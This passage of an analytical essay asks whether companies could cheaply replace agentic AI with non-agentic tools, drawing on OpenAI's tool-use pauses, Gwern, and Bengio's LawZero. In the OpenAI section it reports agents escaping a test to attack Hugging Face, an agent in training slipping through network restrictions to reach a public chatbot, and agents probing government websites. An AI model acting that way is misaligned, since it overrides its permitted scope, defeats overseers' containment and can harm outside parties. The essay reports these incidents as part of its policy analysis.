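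Martin Biggs expects suppliers of business software to exploit this. In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI*, he compares agents with the company-wide planning systems that SAP and Oracle sold in the 1990s. Customers fitted these systems to their own procedures until leaving cost more than staying, and the same suppliers now offer agents that work inside those systems. The mechanism is plausible, but Biggs is an executive at Spinnaker Support, which sells support for such systems to customers who want to depend less on the original supplier. He has an interest in making suppliers' new products look hard to leave, and he gives no figures for the cost of leaving.

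Better evidence on changing suppliers would not settle the objection. The hypothetical retailer, like the bank in the earlier example, could change suppliers easily and be no closer to doing without agents. It would still have 50 employees, promise to answer at night and pay per resolved request.

Some precautions could help with both kinds of switching. Gualtieri advises companies to write simple, precise instructions and, where necessary, to break one agent into several functions so that a new model is more likely to behave like the old one. Splitting an agent this way would move a company some way towards bounded services and make it easier to hand one function back to a person. Tests could also be used for a system that recommends actions if they record which action was right in each case, although they wouldn't show whether an employee would notice a wrong recommendation.

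### When OpenAI withdrew its agents' tools

A closer test would remove autonomy from the agents people already rely on and observe what those people do. OpenAI has twice done something like this internally, for safety reasons.

In July 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI for the first time stopped its research clusters from running its frontier models on work that could execute code or use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed the affected work case by case. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that it also paused some training for two weeks, while smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued.

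OpenAI said its new security standards had imposed great costs and delays on frontier research. This could reflect how much the company depends on agents, but the delays also came from the engineering needed to meet the standards and from holding back training runs. OpenAI did not report separately how much work researchers couldn't do because their models had no tools.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried other ways to find the answer and eventually reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses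 training, evaluation of top AI models*. (Inference means running a trained model.) The wider pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

Under that wording, people at OpenAI could still have used AI in at least two ways. They could have used older agents, since the pause covered only the most capable models. They could perhaps also have asked the most capable models questions without giving them tools. That is the least agentic way to use an agent's weights and would be an ideal test of the objection. Nobody seems to have reported whether they did either, did the work by hand or waited. The reports also don't describe customers losing access to agents. OpenAI later referred to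 resuming "internal inference", which suggests that the pause applied mainly to its own use.

OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Eleven days earlier was 20 September, the date of the original incident, before OpenAI had decided on the wider pause. The tools may therefore have been withdrawn for only about six days.

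OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its agents before ending the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it barred internet access from frontier training and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. These agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. So while OpenAI was holding back its most capable agents, it was still using agents for the security testing that would let it bring them back.

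OpenAI has kept training models to act since then. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents still use browsers, other software and code. Many of OpenAI's recent models are meant to power products such as Dots, an agent that browses and operates apps for its user. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described employees using models for practical work and said that every internal use involving tools was monitored.

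This is consistent with strong lock-in, but OpenAI would have done the same if it thought that agents were more useful and that it had fixed the security problem. The pause was too short to test whether people could reorganise. Recruiting staff, teaching them to handle cases and renegotiating contracts take months, and nobody would start on them during a pause they expected to end soon. OpenAI is also an unusual customer, because it sells agents and can repair them itself.

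The pauses show that a company can withdraw its best agents at short notice without stopping everything else, which is useful for safety even if giving up agents permanently would be expensive. OpenAI expects to pause again, and it could learn much more next time by recording which tasks staff postponed, which they did with older agents and which they did by asking the newest model for advice. If advice were enough for most tasks, that would be good evidence that OpenAI could practically rely less on agents.

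### Shallow deployments

All of this matters less if most companies haven't yet reorganised around agents. Gartner predicts, according to Computer Weekly, that 40 per cent of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent. But it also expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor risk control.

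The first forecast is a poor measure of commitment, because it counts an application even if almost nobody uses its agent. A company could reach a high figure just by installing the latest versions of software it already had. Frenehard says the agents bundled with Sanofi's business software are often confined to one platform. His target for Concierge is more ambitious, since he wants 80 per cent of the company's IT tickets to go through it within two years. But even that figure wouldn't show how many decisions Sanofi had delegated, because a ticket can go through a system that only sorts it and passes it to a technician.

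At the invented retailer, a trial in which the agent handled 750 routine requests a week would replace the work of fewer than four of the 125 people. The retailer might not have cut any jobs or changed its opening hours. If so, it could replace the agent with a recommending system in days, because the people who used to make the decisions would still be there. At this stage the objection is roughly right, and the cost of switching may well depend mostly on how much of the agent's software the company can reuse.

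Cancelled projects also suggest that companies can abandon agents, although a company that cancels one agent may soon buy another. If Gartner is right about the cancellations, the projects that survive until 2028 will tend to be those that saved enough money to justify cutting jobs and changing procedures. The agents doing most of the work could therefore be hard to replace even if the average project is easy to abandon. To find out, a survey would have to ask companies how many decisions their agents make without a person, and whether they still employ anyone who could make those decisions.

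## Why cheap switching may not lead to switching

Agents could go on dominating even if every company could drop them as easily as a retailer that has only run a small trial, or even for free. Agents might simply be more useful, nobody might pay to develop anything else, or developers might switch and then switch back. If lock-in just means that leaving is expensive, the objection is right by definition that cheap switching makes lock-in weak. But people who fear agents want to know whether agents will go on dominating, and cheap switching doesn't rule that out.

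### Gwern's case for agents

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky used the term "tool AI" for a system that works out which action would be best and shows the result to a person. An agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which ranks routes but doesn't drive. He expected advanced AI to work this way by default, since programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action. The writer Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools.

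The argument about usefulness is that a person who approves every action becomes the slowest part of the process. If a system takes nine hours to do an analysis and a person takes one hour to review it, dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If a better system does the analysis in one hour, dropping the review doubles the speed. So as the system gets faster, keeping the reviewer slows the process by a larger proportion. The person may also contribute less and less. In advanced chess, where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

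Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a component fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within about one degree. Testing at random temperatures takes around a thousand tests, while starting at 500 and halving the remaining range each time takes ten. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never occurred in human games.

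Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give answers. The proof requires that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This condition matters because a customer buys the agent that training produced, not the best possible one. If acting instead of only advising gains the customer 5 in each of 99 jobs out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the other, the agent does worse on average than the tool.

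### Work that needs only an answer

Many of Gwern's examples involve choices inside the computation, such as which parts of the input to focus on, how long to keep computing or which settings to use in training. A system can make these choices without pursuing any goal in the world. One of his main examples, the attention mechanism, is now standard in language models, including the pretrained models that a non-agentic design might start from, so both agentic and non-agentic systems benefit from it.

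Choosing experiments is harder to separate from acting. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would reveal. The usual measure is the expected fall in uncertainty,

$$G = H_{\text{before}} - \mathbb{E}[H_{\text{after}}],$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. If two theories are equally likely, a test that settles the matter is worth one bit. A test that comes out positive 90 per cent of the time under one theory and 10 per cent under the other is worth about 0.53 bits, while one with rates of 60 and 40 per cent is worth only 0.03. A predictor could rank the tests this way and leave a scientist to choose one and run it. Bengio accepts that a system which chose and ran the experiments itself would be an agent.

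The longer the experiments take, the less keeping the scientist slows the research. If each experiment takes 30 days and the scientist needs a day to choose the next one, an agent that chose instantly would save about 3 per cent of the time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes tests in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics and program search a computer can check a candidate solution almost for free. A person who approved every step would therefore slow the work much more in mathematics. Zitnik expects scientists to keep choosing which experiments to pursue, but also wants AI systems that reason over months and learn from delayed results, which is well beyond what AlphaFold does.

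AlphaFold is the best evidence that a bounded predictor can be enough for important scientific work. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* notes that it earned Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a share of a Nobel prize, and that a related company is using an updated version to develop 17 candidate drug molecules. But the same article describes a system from Sakana AI that its creators say can do every task in writing a scientific paper. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review for a leading conference, a round that almost a third of the human-written papers failed.

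Forecasting and oversight seem to need agency even less. A customer who buys a forecast usually wants a number, and a guardrail has to estimate the risk of harm, not pursue a goal. However, Bengio said when he launched LawZero that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). If Gwern is right that agency makes an AI more intelligent, a non-agentic guardrail built with the same resources would fall short. Bengio expects the opposite because he thinks a Scientist AI would reason in a more structured way and learn causes as well as patterns, so it would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Nobody can test this until LawZero has trained one.

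A guardrail also supplements an agent rather than replacing it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes Scientist AI's first role as monitoring systems such as Claude and Gemini. Even if it did this perfectly, agents could remain as dominant as before, or perhaps become more so if the guardrail made customers trust them more.

### Dominance without lock-in

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, explains in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies are trying to make AI agentic because their users want it. If users would still want agents after equal investment in the alternatives, the dominance of agents isn't lock-in. The objection would then be right, but people who think agents are dangerous would still have reason to worry.

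Buyers can also choose a system that is worse overall when some of its harm falls on other people. Suppose an agent is worth 100 to its buyer and a non-agentic system is worth 90, but the agent causes an expected harm of 30 to other people. The buyer chooses the agent, although the total benefit is 70 with the agent and 90 with the non-agentic system. This would happen even if switching cost nothing and both designs had received the same investment.

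The distinction affects what a government should do. If the problem is lock-in, paying once to develop the alternative might be enough, because users would then choose it. If buyers prefer agents and ignore the harm, a single payment achieves little, and the government needs a lasting measure, such as a tax, liability for damage or a rule. If the buyer in the example had to pay for the harm, the agent's value to them would fall to 70, and they would choose the non-agentic system.

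Insurance could give companies some reason to switch away from agents. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, so companies may have to bear more of the risk themselves. Bengio expects the first demand for Scientist AI to come from fields such as banking and the military, where one bad action can be disastrous. Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

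### An alternative that nobody funds

Free switching doesn't help users if there is nothing good enough to switch to. Wiblin asked Bengio why companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it would be more capable. Bengio answered that they didn't yet understand it, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics at the time. He added that fierce competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current approach, and that they have the money to try a different one but find it hard to spare the attention.

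Each backer's decision may also depend on what it expects the others to do. Suppose users face no switching cost, and ten possible backers are each deciding whether to put 10 units into a non-agentic design. If at least six invest, the design becomes competitive and each investor gets back 15 units. If fewer invest, they lose their 10 units. A backer should therefore invest only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that at least five others will. If all ten are optimistic, they all invest and make a profit, but if all ten are pessimistic, nobody invests and the design goes nowhere, which makes their pessimism seem justified.

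A shared foundation model makes this trap easier to escape. If reuse cuts each contribution from 10 units to 1 and the return stays at 15, a backer needs only a 7 per cent chance that enough others will join. This supports the objection only if the cheaper version earns the same return.

Competition for talent and the design of benchmarks can sustain the neglect of non-agentic AI. Researchers tend to go where they can get computing power, colleagues and pay. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires or billionaires. In the article, Bengio urges researchers who care about humanity and democracy to reconsider their work. LawZero can't offer them shares because it is a non-profit, a structure it chose to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's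 *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 require a system to act, so a pure predictor can't get a score, and investors who compare results may never notice it.

A company that is behind in building agents has more reason to try something else. Wiblin suggested that a leading company wouldn't want to move, say, 20 per cent of its staff to an idea that might fail, whereas a company far behind could take the lead if the idea worked. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company likely to try it.

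### LawZero and Anthropic

Bengio said in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected hundreds of millions from governments soon. Patriquin reported in July that it had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year. In September, LawZero announced a commitment of up to C$300 million (about US$215 million at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar) from Canada and Germany, which will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*.

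The figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the past twelve months. Together with revenue from the end of 2025, these figures imply about 5,300 employees. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives its spending on computing, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the total it has raised.

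| | LawZero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 40 | About 5,300 |
| Money raised | About $35 million, plus up to $215 million promised | $141 billion |
| Computing | Donated by NVIDIA, with a dedicated system planned in Canada | $8.95 billion in six months, including infrastructure |

NVIDIA made its donation in July 2026, but LawZero did not disclose the amount. The whole Canadian and German commitment would pay for a little over four days of Anthropic's computing at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference in development spending, because part of Anthropic's computing serves customers. But even if only a tenth went to development, the commitment would pay for six weeks of it. Anthropic has also signed long-term commitments worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030.

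Given these figures, the current performance of the two designs is very weak evidence of how they would compare after equal investment. But investors might have judged correctly that agents are better, so the figures don't show that non-agentic designs deserve more money.

### What a cheap demonstration can do

A defender of the objection could reply that a small group doesn't need Anthropic's budget. It can take an open model that somebody else paid to pretrain, demonstrate the new design on it and use the results to raise more money. This is Bengio's strategy. According to TRT World, he said when he launched LawZero that the point was to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. The first step can be cheap, since Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on a single machine.

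LawZero's recent success is only partial evidence for the strategy, because the money came before the demonstration. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to show its first working products in 2027. Canada and Germany seem to have acted on Bengio's theory, his reputation and their own wish for advanced AI that they control. Their commitment shows that a neglected approach can win support without a finished product. But Bengio is the world's most cited living scientist, and unknown researchers with an equally good design might have got nothing.

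A successful demonstration might still not persuade investors that a full-scale Scientist AI would be worth billions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model would make the demonstration cheap, but the resulting model would lack the full design's mathematical guarantee. A small model trained from scratch would be far less capable than the leading agents.

Companies could also respond by adding LawZero's guardrail to their agents and changing nothing else. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that his team would celebrate even if rivals' models became so safe that nobody bought its product. LawZero hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, and regards a completely new model of its own as only a possibility. It could therefore achieve its goal of making AI safe without non-agentic systems replacing many agents.

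### Switching back

If a developer can move cheaply from agents to a non-agentic design, it can usually move back as cheaply. In Karnofsky's terms, the developer keeps the calculation of the best action but has the system carry out that action instead of showing it. A developer that kept its old agent's weights doesn't need to build anything to switch back.

Bengio plans to make a version of this move. After the guardrail, the next stage of his programme is an agent built from the predictor, which would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The same network would estimate the risk of harm, and joint training would keep it from favouring actions for which that estimate is uncertain. Bengio thinks this agent could have the same kind of safety guarantee as the predictor, and he acknowledges that the demand is for agents.

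Ordinary use of a tool AI could create pressure to go back to agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else the owner could use, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. A company that asked its planning tool how to cut costs could get this answer even if the tool had no wish to act. The company could tell the tool to leave itself out of its plans, but it would then be knowingly accepting worse ones.

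Low switching costs make a promise to give up agents easy to break. Suppose a developer would earn an extra 20 units a month by returning to agents. If returning would cost 500, the promise is safe for about two years even if the developer cares only about money. If it would cost 5, the extra income would cover it in about a week. To make its promise believable, the developer would have to deliberately make returning harder, perhaps by agreeing to pay a large penalty or by giving outsiders a veto.

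Anthropic's structure partly fits the second option. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down AI development unless the whole industry does. Giving up agents would be a bigger sacrifice than slowing down, so there is even less reason to expect Anthropic to do it alone.

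When several developers make the promise together, low switching costs make it easier to break but may also discourage them from breaking it, because rivals can follow quickly. Suppose two developers each earn 50 a month while both keep the promise. If one breaks it, that developer earns 70 a month until the other follows, and then both earn 40. If the other follows within a month, the first gains 20 and then loses 10 a month for the remaining 23 months of a two-year period, leaving it 210 worse off than if both had kept the promise. If the other takes a year to follow, the first gains 120 overall.

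This protection fails if the other developer doesn't notice the switch. A company could sell only non-agentic systems while using agents for its own research, and outsiders wouldn't notice for some time. The protection also fails if a one-month lead is enough to put the company permanently ahead.

A rule that binds every developer removes the fear of losing customers to a rival that still sells agents. If switching is easy, the rule would also be less of a burden, so governments might be more willing to adopt it. Bengio expects governments to regulate more readily once someone has shown that AI can be both safe and capable. But inspectors would have to check more than once that a company had converted its products, because the company could turn them back into agents in an afternoon by adding a short scaffold.

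Inspectors would do better to watch for the steps that are still expensive, such as large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which takes a lot of computing power and is harder to hide than a short program. This training teaches models to recover from their mistakes, so an agent assembled from a predictor without it would probably be much worse at long tasks. The rule would be easiest to enforce if the objection's third premise were false and much of what goes into an agent were neither cheap nor reusable. If all of it were cheap, almost anyone could break the rule without being caught. Countries that distrust each other would need reliable ways to verify compliance, and Bengio says too few people are working on them.

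A ban on agents that later lapsed could make their return more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that better planning tools pose no direct existential threat but will accelerate agents when they arrive. If developers spent five years improving predictors under a ban, the first agents afterward could use all five years of progress at once. The essay considers whether researchers should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive before the tools get too good. That advice depends on the assumption that people will build agents whatever the law says. It also leaves out the possibility that five years would be long enough to finish and test the guardrails agents would need.
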